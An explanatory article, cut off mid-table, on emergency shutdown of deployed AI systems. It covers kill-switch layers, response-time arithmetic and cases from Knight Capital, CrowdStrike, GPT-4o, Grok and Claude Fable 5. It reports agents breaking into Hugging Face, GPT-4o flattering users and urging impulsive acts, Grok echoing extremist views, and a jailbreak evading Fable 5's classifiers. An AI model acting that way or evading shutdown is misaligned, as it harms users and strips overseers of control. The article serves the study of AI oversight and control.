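# Emergency shutdown of a deployed AI system: acting within minutes and the danger of untested measures

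## What has to happen between a failure and a stop

An emergency shutdown means quickly stopping an AI system that people already use because it is doing harm or seems about to. Staff at the operator, the company or public body that runs the system, have to notice the trouble, decide to act, stop the right thing and check that it has stopped. Much of what engineers know about such emergencies comes from ordinary software, which has needed emergency shutdowns for decades. In 2012, for example, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out orders for 45 minutes. Emergency shutdown became more pressing for AI once companies began to deploy agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

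Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that powerful AI systems lack the red button that public discussion tends to picture, because they run across many computers: "There's no single plug to pull." Operators instead have various kill switches, which are mechanisms for stopping an AI system's activity quickly on command. Each one reaches only some parts of the system. Operators may also never have tried some of them, and an untested command given in a hurry can fail to stop the system or break something else.

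### What is running, and where an operator can cut it

A trained model consists of a very large set of stored numbers, the model weights. To serve users, the operator loads copies of the weights onto many servers and runs them to produce output, a process called inference. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which describes bugs that had degraded its Claude models' answers, shows how widely a model can be distributed. The models are too large for one chip, so Anthropic splits them over tens of chips or more. It uses three types of hardware, and customers reach the models through its own interface or through Amazon's and Google's clouds. One fix that Anthropic deployed on September 4, 2025 had fully reached its own platform and Google's by September 16, and Amazon's by September 18. This was a routine repair, so it doesn't indicate how fast Anthropic could cut service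 in an emergency, but it does show that a single change can reach different platforms on different days.

Requests reach the servers through an access layer, software that checks which account each request comes from and sends it to a suitable server. The requests often come from the customer's own software, which may call the model thousands of times a day and act on the answers. An agent's tools may also run on the customer's side, with credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) for email, payments or a code repository. The AI company can stop supplying such an agent with output, but it usually can't revoke a password that the customer's bank issued.

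An operator can therefore cut at several layers:

| Where the operator cuts | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One request or session | A single conversation or task | Other sessions with the same fault |
| One agent or account | Everything under that identity | The same fault in other accounts |
| One feature or tool | One ability, such as running code | The model's other uses |
| One model version | That version, wherever the operator serves it | Other versions |
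| All inference | All model output from the operator's servers | Programs that earlier output started |
| Network and credentials | Access to outside systems | Computation inside the cut-off machines |
| Power | The machines themselves | Copies on machines elsewhere |

Commercial products already offer the narrowest stops. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, as Axios describes it, halts a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims that the order holds even against an agent trying to evade it. A wider stop can cover a whole model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to one long-running model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, and later restored limited access. After the Hugging Face break-in,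 OpenAI stopped inference with its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Even a stop this broad may leave some processes running. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that Control Room, the stopping system OpenAI announced in November 2026, cuts off a job's access to further model output within 35 seconds but leaves the job's own code running.

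Containment means separating an active system from whatever would let it do more harm, mainly by cutting its networks and credentials. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes this from destroying the system. A contained system may continue to exist as long as it can't operate freely, and responders deal with it permanently afterwards. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends milder measures for a suspicious agent, such as pausing its tools, making it simulate actions or requiring a human to approve each one. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the security researcher Jim Sherlock recommends time-limited credentials, which end an agent's access even if nobody acts.

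Cutting power is the crudest layer of shutdown and in principle the surest. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in September 2025 that safety software "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware." TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reported that he wanted kill switches built into the hardware so that he could be sure of this, though he wasn't saying that the plug would fail.

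### The stages of an emergency

At every layer, the same three stages come between the failure and the stop. Detection time runs from the start of the harmful activity until someone or something raises an alarm. Decision time runs from the alarm until a person or program orders a stop. Execution time runs from the order until the activity can no longer continue. The operator then verifies that the activity has ended and begins recovery, which means repairing the damage and restoring service.

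*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) provides a good catalogue of what can go wrong at each stage. It applies hazard-analysis methods from safety-critical industries to an imagined AI company, based on public documents, whose engineers use a coding agent. A language model drafted and grouped the failure scenarios and the researchers checked them, so the catalogue is a list of candidate failure scenarios, with no information about how often any of them happens.

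Several of the scenarios are simply delays. A warning can sit in a queue, which lengthens detection. Staff can recognise the danger but miss their chance to act while waiting for approval, which lengthens decision. Carlucci and colleagues found that the safety frameworks AI companies publish describe a power to pause or restrict a model without naming who holds it, although they do name an officer who can authorise temporary internal deployment before a full audit. The companies may well have settled this internally, but where they haven't, staff will spend the first minutes of an emergency finding out who may give the order. For AI built into business software, IT Brew also raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT has the authority to shut it down.

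Execution can fail even after the operator has acted. The operator may withdraw a permission while the agent still holds a credential issued before the change, or send the stop command to one machine after the infrastructure has moved the process to another. A stopped process may also have started others that keep running. Verification is needed to catch these cases. If it finds anything still running, execution isn't over and the harm is still accruing, even if the dashboard shows that the system has stopped.

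### How much harm each stage lets through

If harm accrues at a steady rate r, the harm before the stop is

r × (detection time + decision time + execution time).

In an invented example, an online shop's customer-service agent begins paying refunds to people who never asked for one, at $2,000 a minute. The shop needs 90 minutes to notice, 25 to decide to stop the agent and 5 to carry out the stop, so it loses $240,000 over 120 minutes. A kill switch that worked instantly would save $10,000 of that, while halving the detection time would save $90,000.

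Saving a minute at any stage reduces the loss by $2,000, so the stage worth shortening is the one where minutes are easiest to save, usually the longest. That stage can change as the operator improves. If the shop adds an alarm on total refunds that cuts detection to 10 minutes, the loss falls to $80,000, and the 25 minutes spent deciding now account for most of it.

Reliability engineers at Google have used a calculation similar to this one for years. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown estimates the minutes lost to a fault each year by adding the time to detect it to the time to repair it, then multiplying by how often it happens and the share of users it affects. Slides on the method, hosted by the computing association USENIX, give two illustrative faults. In the first, an operator accidentally deletes a database, which takes 5 minutes to detect and 480 to repair, affects all users and happens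 once in 1,460 days. In the second, a new release breaks an uncommon type of request, which takes 1,440 minutes to detect and 30 to repair, affects 2% of users and happens once in 90 days. The formula gives about 120 lost minutes a year for each, but better monitoring could prevent nearly all of the second loss and almost none of the first.

Brown's repair time combines everything that happens after the alarm. For an AI emergency, it seems better to separate decision from execution, since the decision depends mostly on people and their authority, and execution mostly on engineering. Brown also warns against trusting the precision of such figures and suggests aiming for estimates within a factor of ten.

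The weakest assumption here is that harm accumulates at a steady rate. Under that assumption, taking 20 minutes off any stage of the two-hour emergency would cut the total harm by a sixth. If the rate doubled every 20 minutes, as it might when agents start further agents, the same 20 minutes would cut the total roughly in half. The calculation isn't useful for harm that happens all at once, such as when an agent publishes a secret file in its first second.

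### When to pause on an uncertain alarm

In the example the alarm was true, but real responders don't yet know whether theirs is. The simplest rule for them compares the expected losses from pausing and from carrying on. Suppose a pause causes a loss C whether or not the alarm is true, and prevents a loss H if the alarm is true. If p is the probability that the alarm is true, carrying on causes a loss of p × H on average. The responder should therefore pause when p × H exceeds C, or equivalently when p is greater than C divided by H.

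Suppose the refund alarm sounds at one in the morning, and the responder can either pause the agent or leave it running until staff arrive at six. The figures are again invented. If the alarm is true, five hours of false refunds at $2,000 a minute come to $600,000. Pausing closes customer service for the night and costs $30,000 in lost business, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is true is above 5%. If one in ten alarms of this type is true, the expected harm from leaving the agent running is $60,000, and the responder should pause it. At one in fifty, the expected harm falls to $12,000, and the agent should keep running.

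A switch that stops only part of the system makes it reasonable to act on much weaker evidence. If the shop can hold refunds while the agent keeps answering questions, the pause might cost $3,000, and the threshold drops to half a percent.

The rule also leaves out the option of checking first. Suppose ten minutes of checking would settle whether the alarm is true. If it is true, checking first costs $50,000 ($20,000 in refunds during the check, then $30,000 for the pause). With p at 10%, that averages $5,000, compared with $30,000 for pausing at once, so the responder should check. But if the agent were losing $50,000 a minute, the same check would cost $53,000 on average, and it would be better to pause first and investigate afterwards.

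When estimating C, the operator is likely to leave out harm to others. Other services may depend on the model, and IT Brew notes that a shutdown could disrupt critical ones. If a hospital's booking system runs on the model, a shutdown harms the hospital in ways the AI company never sees, and this harm probably grows the longer the pause lasts.

The rule also treats each alarm in isolation. If an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, nine in ten justified pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. Carlucci and colleagues describe a scenario in which a false stop erodes trust, making people less likely to order another stop or comply with one. Even if a responder follows the rule perfectly for a month, people may ignore the alarm the next month.

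Waiting for more evidence may reduce false stops, but it delays necessary ones and may prevent some. *OpenSec* (2026) tested AI models as incident responders in simulated attacks containing misleading evidence. GPT-5.2 acted fastest, containing something after investigating 27% of the episode on average, and it took containment action in every episode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until 70% and acted in only 62.5% of episodes. It had the lowest false-positive rate, though this was still 45%. Both models have since been superseded, and the comparison can't show that waiting caused the difference because the models may differ in other ways.

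### Systems that act faster than their overseers

All of this assumes that there is time to respond. Carlucci and colleagues list a lack of time as a separate hazard and therefore require oversight to detect and intervene faster than the AI system operates for any safety-relevant action. They compare a latency with a "velocity", which is best read as meaning that the intervention has to arrive before the action is complete. If oversight is slower than that, the system must detect the gap and either throttle the AI system or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up. If harm has already resulted, the operator must halt the system, audit everything it did in the meantime, repair the damage and change the design before restarting.

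The published arrangements in the study fall well short. A human reviews a flagged session around 30 minutes after the interaction ends, and both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that examines sessions after completion. A hypothetical agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in half an hour.

Holding back outputs is the more interesting remedy because it can bring the harm-rate sum down to zero. If the shop delayed every refund by a little over two hours, longer than detection, decision and execution together, it could cancel all the false ones before any money left. Honest customers would also have to wait two hours, so an operator would want to reserve such delays for actions that can do serious harm and are hard to reverse.

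Automated checks can be much quicker than people. *AIR* (2026), which builds incident response into agents, found that checking whether an incident had occurred took a small fraction of the agent's total running time. Containment and recovery typically took about as long as the agent's own work. So a program can plausibly meet the speed requirement for incidents that someone has written a rule for. Carlucci and colleagues derived that requirement by stating the opposite of a hazard, and they had no operational data to confirm how often the hazard arises.

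### What a stop leaves in place

Stopping a model prevents further actions but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones on other people's systems. By then, a bank may have paid a refund, a recipient may have read an email, or an automated pipeline may have put the model's code into a product. For an agent that exceeded its permissions, the clean-up that Carlucci and colleagues require includes revoking any credentials the agent derived, removing accounts and services it created, and restoring settings it changed. The people doing this need to know what the agent did, so *SoK* recommends keeping tamper-evident logs of every tool call and preserving a suspect session's state when cutting off its access.

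The stop can also cause damage. A process that dies after deleting old records but before writing new ones leaves the operator with neither, and one that held exclusive access to a shared resource may leave it locked for everyone else. Returning to an earlier version can then fail too. Brown's sample risk table lists a bad release that takes down the whole service when nobody has tested the rollback, and he rates it common and catastrophic. In Carlucci and colleagues' last scenario, a correction introduces new defects because its author didn't know all the side effects of the original fault.

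## Knight Capital and CrowdStrike: emergency changes that were not tested

Two software failures show how a hurried change can cause more damage than it prevents. In 2012, engineers at the trading firm Knight Capital tried to stop a runaway program but removed the wrong software, which spread the fault to seven healthy servers. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a protective update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. Neither case involved a modern AI model. CrowdStrike's product contains machine-learning models, but the faulty update was a file of matching rules separate from them.

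Knight's engineers made their change during an emergency, whereas CrowdStrike's update was routine. The update still went out through a channel built for emergencies, which skipped the precautions the company took with its other software.

### One missed server at Knight Capital

Knight was a broker in Jersey City that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated the failure and published the fullest account of it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

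The fault was in SMARS, a program that received a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. SMARS included a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent was filled.

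In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that used to switch Power Peg on. On July 27 technicians began copying the code to Knight's eight servers, a few at a time, and one technician missed a server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. A flagged order would now trigger the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

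At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so the firm missed almost 90 minutes of warning.

When trading opened, the eighth server sent child orders continuously for every flagged parent order it received. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

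### How the repair spread the fault

While the orders poured out, Knight's technology team searched for the cause on the live system. In one of its attempts at a fix, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. The SEC doesn't explain why, but the reasoning was probably that the trouble had started on the same morning as the new software, so removing the software should end it. The result was the opposite:

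1. Before the change, the seven servers ran the new code whenever a flagged order arrived, and they handled those orders correctly.
2. Uninstalling the new code left these servers with the old Power Peg code.
3. Customers' orders kept arriving with the flag set.
4. Each flagged order that reached one of the seven servers now started Power Peg there, and the server sent child orders without end.

The team had rolled the system back to an earlier version, which is a standard remedy for a bad release. But the earlier version had been harmless only because orders didn't use the flag, and by August 1 they did. Sending one flagged order to a rolled-back test server would probably have exposed the problem.

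Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would have stopped the orders whether the fault was on one server or all eight, so it required no diagnosis.

### Forty minutes between the alarm and the stop

The SEC puts Knight's loss at over $460 million, or about $10.2 million a minute for 45 minutes. The firm's own figure was $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

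This is only an average. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short. The final loss depended on the prices at which it could close those positions. The pace of trading also varied. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, found that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange peaked at 9:58, at six times its recent average.

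Exchange officials noticed the problem quickly and called Knight at about 9:35, according to a press report that relied on unnamed sources and is quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). If Knight lost money at a constant rate, it lost about $50 million in the five minutes before the call and about $410 million in the 40 minutes after it.

Accounts differ on who stopped the trading. The report quoted by Slashdot says the exchange called Knight several times and then decided to shut the firm off, while Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) says Knight disabled the program by 10:15. In either case, people inside and outside the firm knew something was badly wrong long before anyone stopped it.

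Part of the explanation is that Knight hadn't decided who should halt trading, or on what grounds. The SEC found no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident and concluded that the technology team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, looking for the cause must have seemed natural, but Knight kept losing money while staff searched.

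Knight also had no rehearsed way of stopping SMARS. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that trading firms typically have a command that halts trading at once, and one former high-speed trader told them that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him. One of Knight's trading groups did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies that took effect when losses passed a limit.

Knight's monitoring made it harder to find the fault while trading continued. Senior staff noticed at the opening that unwanted shares were building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the account also held positions from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The limit also wasn't connected to the system that sent orders, so exceeding it didn't stop them.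 The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect almost immediately.

Knight needed emergency financing to survive the week and merged with another firm the following year. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement and said the case was its first enforcement action under the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

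### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is security software that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to the sensor. New code went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent out files of rules describing suspicious behaviour, which it calls Rapid Response Content, so that it could react to new threats without changing the code. These files were not released in stages.

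The update of July 19, 2024 was one of these files. It was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, not to block an attack in progress, and CrowdStrike describes it as part of regular operations.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule, introduced in February, that had 21 fields although the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because every earlier rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there. One of the rules released on July 19 required a specific match in the 21st field. The program that checks files before release was written to expect 21 values from the sensor, so it passed the file. On customers' machines, the sensor read past the end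 of its list of values and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a good version at 05:27, 78 minutes later. It hasn't said how much of that time it spent noticing the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices and an average of about 109,000 for each minute the file was live. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Representative Eric Swalwell listed grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency call systems, and cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

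Withdrawing the file protected machines that had been switched off or offline during the 78 minutes. It did little for machines that had already crashed, because the bad file was still on their disks. The sensor's driver loads early in start-up to catch malware that also starts early, so on each restart the sensor could read the bad file and crash Windows before the machine had downloaded the good one.

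Restarting an affected machine sometimes gave it time to download the corrected file before it crashed again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart on a wired network, which connects faster than wifi. According to BornCity's *Microsoft's analysis of the CrowdStrike incident and recommendations*, administrators had to try up to 15 restarts. If restarting failed, someone had to remove the faulty file by hand, and an encrypted machine might need a recovery key first.

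CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but recovery took ten days because the fault had disabled the machines that needed to download the fix. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on July 22. More than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by the evening of July 24, and about 99% were by July 29. Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery (Microsoft, 2024).

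### A stop that works or a repair nobody has tried

The pausing rule compares stopping a system with letting it run. Knight's engineers had a third option, a precise repair that would have kept the business going if it had worked. OpenAI's hurried repair of July 5 and 6, 2026 is an example of the same option for AI. Extending the rule to cover repairs means considering what happens if the repair fails as well as if it succeeds.

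The online shop's agent pays false refunds at $2,000 a minute (all figures here are invented). Shutting the agent down takes 5 minutes, always works and costs $40,000, made up of $30,000 in lost business and $10,000 in refunds paid in the meantime. An engineer proposes rewriting the agent's refund rule instead. The change takes 10 minutes to write and install and another 5 to assess. If it fails, the shop shuts the agent down, which takes 5 more minutes.

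| Choice and result | Chance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Certain | $40,000 |
| Try the repair, and it works | 50% | $20,000 |
| Try the repair, and nothing changes | 30% | $70,000 |
| Try the repair, and refunds speed up fivefold | 20% | $150,000 |

The repair costs $61,000 on average, so the shop should shut the agent down, even though a repair that beats the shutdown is more likely than either failure.

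More generally, let S be the loss from stopping at once, R the loss if the repair works and F the average loss if it fails. With a probability p of success, trying the repair first is better when

p × R + (1 − p) × F < S,

which, as long as F is larger than R, is the same as

p > (F − S) / (F − R).

In the example, F is $102,000 because three out of five failures change nothing and the other two make matters worse. The repair would need about a 76% chance of working.

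An untested repair can still be the better choice, most clearly when stopping is very expensive. If the fault appears on the shop's busiest weekend and a shutdown costs $200,000 in lost business, the repair needs only about a 25% chance of success to be worth trying. At even odds, it costs $146,000 on average, compared with $210,000 for stopping. A repair also becomes attractive when the harm is slow. If false refunds cost $100 a minute and a shutdown costs the original $30,000, a 10% chance of success is enough, because a failed attempt loses very little money.

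Fast harm favors shutting down at once. If the shop were losing $20,000 a minute, it would lose $200,000 while the engineer wrote and installed the change, but only $130,000 by shutting down immediately. The repair would be the wrong choice even if it were certain to work. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute repair would have cost about $100 million before anyone knew whether it had worked. Stopping its router for the rest of the day would surely have cost less, especially as customers could send their orders elsewhere. The brokerage TD Ameritrade, for example, described Knight as one of many firms it used.

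p is the weak point in this calculation. Knight and CrowdStrike are famous because their changes went wrong, and regulators rarely report on hurried repairs that work, so we can't tell from these cases how often such repairs fail. Engineers' confidence isn't a reliable guide either. CrowdStrike says it released the July file partly because earlier rules of the same type had worked and because it trusted its checking program. But the earlier rules had never used the 21st field, and the checking program contained the same miscount. Earlier successes and automated checks should raise p only if they test the part that might fail.

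The calculation also assumes that the shutdown still works after a failed repair. CrowdStrike's file broke the machines' connection to the company, which shows that a bad change can remove the means of reversing it. If a repair might disable the shutdown, F could be far larger than the table suggests, and responders should be slower to try the repair.

### Changing a few machines first

A responder who isn't sure a repair will work can limit the damage by trying it on a small part of the system first. Knight's team could have uninstalled the new code from one of the seven healthy servers and watched that server. If it had begun sending too many orders, the team could have left the other six unchanged. To notice the excess, the team would have had to compare the orders entering the server with those leaving it, a check that the SEC found was missing from SMARS, Knight's order router.

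Operators use the same idea for ordinary releases when they stage a rollout, sending a change to a small share of machines or users first so that faults show before it reaches the rest. This only helps if those machines use the change in real work. Knight had installed its new code in stages over several days, but the exchange's scheme didn't start until August 1, so there were apparently no flagged orders to reveal the missed server.

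CrowdStrike adopted staged rollout for its rule files after the crash. By its account, each file now goes to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, with a wait after each step. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines, the July fault would have hit about 85,000 of them. A short wait would probably have been enough to catch the problem, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it a particular type of routine notification.

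A staged release makes everyone outside the first group wait for protection. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company was built on observing threats, deciding and acting faster than its adversaries. Swalwell had warned in his opening statement that "speed cannot come at the cost of operability."

How long to test an update before releasing it depends on quantities that an operator can at least estimate. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a company protects 10 million machines and an attack is breaking into 1,000 unprotected ones an hour, at $5,000 each. Testing an update on 1% of machines for an hour costs about $5 million in extra break-ins. If a faulty update costs $500 for every machine it crashes, releasing it to all of them costs $5 billion, nearly all of which the test would avoid. The hour-long test is worthwhile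 if the chance of such a fault is above roughly 1 in 1,000. A ten-minute test that caught the fault just as well would be worthwhile if the chance were above about 1 in 6,000.

Meyers testified that CrowdStrike had gone a decade without a failure like this one. If it had released one rule file a day (another invented figure), the failure rate would be about 1 in 3,650. At that rate, the ten-minute wait makes sense but the hour doesn't. In an attack a hundred times faster, even ten minutes would be too long unless the chance of a fault exceeded about 1 in 60. The actual file of July 19 only collected data, so delaying it a few hours would have done very little harm, and CrowdStrike had little to gain by releasing it quickly.

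Swalwell pointed out that the security firm Symantec had crashed customers' machines with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then adopted the same precaution, releasing updates in increments. It also moved code out of the kernel and built a mechanism to return a machine to a working state automatically. A faulty update can still crash the first group of machines in a staged release, but with such a mechanism they can recover without downloading anything. At a summit in September 2024, Microsoft and security companies discussed sharing such deployment practices across the industry, according to Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024).

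### Review before the emergency

One could object to this advice about testing because responders in an emergency don't have time for a proper review. At Knight, a five-minute review by a colleague would have cost about $50 million at the average rate of loss. CrowdStrike's later repairs also show that careful changes take time. On the day of the crash, its engineers wrote a patch to catch miscounted fields, but the patch didn't enter production until July 27, and the company scheduled further checks for August 19.

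Most of the review could have been done before the emergency, although the objection is right about the emergency itself. The SEC found that a double-check of the installation could have caught the missed server, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. CrowdStrike had nearly five months between releasing the new type of rule and the crash. One test with a specific value in the 21st field would have exposed the fault. The company has since required such a test for every field and promised to test rollbacks.

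Preparation works better for stops than for repairs, because disconnecting a router from the market involves the same steps whatever has gone wrong inside it, while nobody can rehearse the repair of an unforeseen fault. An operator can decide beforehand who may order the disconnection and at what level of loss, practise it on a quiet day and measure how long it takes. Once the system is off, engineers can test their repair properly, and taking longer only prolongs the loss of service.

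Rehearsals also carry some risk. In October 2011 Knight ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend using artificial data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by adding a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and tightening the controls on that one system. According to the SEC, it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and one of them, SMARS, failed ten months after the test.

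## Withdrawing a deployed model: GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Fable 5

Unlike Knight's engineers, operators of a chatbot can change how the system behaves by rewriting a few sentences of plain English. They can also switch off one of its features or replace the model behind it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, switched off the public replies of its chatbot Grok after some of them were antisemitic. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off everyone's access to its newest model, Claude Fable 5, three days after launch, to comply with a US government order.

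### GPT-4o: a quick edit and a slow rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an OpenAI post from the same week.

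OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, and the rollback took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a post from Tuesday, April 29, in which chief executive Sam Altman wrote that free users already had the old version and paying users were still waiting for it.

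A few expert testers told OpenAI before launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users in a small trial liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI thinks made the model more agreeable. The trial probably had the same blind spot as the training, since people who enjoy agreement would also have rated the flattering version well in the trial. CrowdStrike's checking program had failed in much the same way.

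A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The model reads it with each request, so the operator can edit one text and quickly apply the new wording on every server without changing the model's weights. OpenAI edited its system prompt to reduce much of the harm while it prepared a more thorough fix, but gave no measurement of how well the edit worked.

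The edit couldn't remove the tendency to flatter, because training had changed the weights to make flattering answers more likely and a written instruction leaves the weights unchanged. The instruction might work when someone asks for an opinion on a poem but fail late in a long, emotional conversation, where most of the text in the model's context encourages flattery. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. Neither the edit nor the rollback could help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

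Restoring the old weights removes the tendency, but it is slow on a large service. OpenAI's only explanation for taking a day is that it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The work generally takes time because each server holds the model's weights in the memory of its chips. To change them, the operator stops sending that server new requests, lets it finish the current ones, loads the other version and checks that it answers properly. Meanwhile, the remaining servers carry its traffic. Suppose an operator can spare 5% of its servers at a time and each batch takes an hour (invented figures). Replacing the model everywhere then takes 20 hours. Taking out 20% at a time would cut that to five hours, but at a busy time of day it might overload the remaining servers and cause an outage.

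Knight had to choose between repairing its system and stopping it, but OpenAI could do both because a prompt edit doesn't interfere with a rollback. If the edit works, it reduces the harm during the day the rollback takes, and if it does nothing, the operator loses very little. But the edit could also make things worse. Prompt edits are easy to make but their effects are hard to predict, and one caused the emergency at xAI.

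### Grok: when the instructions are the fault

Grok publicly answers people who tag it in posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the prompt for these replies to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. In a statement on X the next day, xAI said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. The statement included the time of the change but not when xAI noticed or reversed it.

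xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could inspect every change, and to add checks so that employees couldn't alter a prompt without review. It also promised a monitoring team, on duty around the clock, for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The second incident began less than two months later. According to xAI's July 12 account, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 restored discarded instructions. These included instructions not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. When users posted extremist views, Grok echoed them, and some of its replies praised Hitler. xAI said it noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and began to investigate. It switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

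The controls from May didn't prevent this. xAI traced the fault to code that ran before the reply bot and fed it instructions, so a rule about who may edit the prompt might never have applied. Publishing the prompt wouldn't help either if the running system used different text. The monitoring team should have been more useful, but xAI hasn't explained whether it was working by July or when the first offensive reply appeared, so we can't tell how long the team missed the problem that night.

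Several hours also passed between xAI noticing the problem in the morning and switching off Grok's replies in the afternoon. xAI ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible. If it ran them while Grok was still posting, it repeated Knight's mistake.

Engineers can switch off a feature without diagnosing the fault, just as Knight could have disconnected its router without a diagnosis, but this also stops the harmless replies. Editing the prompt keeps the service running but works only if the engineers have found the right words to change, and replacing the model works only if the fault is in the weights. xAI said the July fault was independent of the underlying model, so a day-long rollback like OpenAI's would not have fixed it. OpenAI had no convenient feature to disable because the flattery could appear in any answer, so it had to change the instructions, replace the model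 or close ChatGPT.

### Claude Fable 5: an order from outside

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 although nobody had reported that it was harming anyone. The company had launched it on June 9, 2026 together with Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it to defend against cyberattacks. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block what look like requests for help with hacking.

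Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, raised the alarm after its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next 24 hours from unnamed sources on both sides. Anthropic gave its own times in two posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The monitoring service IsDown kept copies of the notices that Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published that night, as *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The times below are Eastern, and the AWS time is converted from IsDown's record, which is assumed to be in UTC.

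| When | What happened | According to |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
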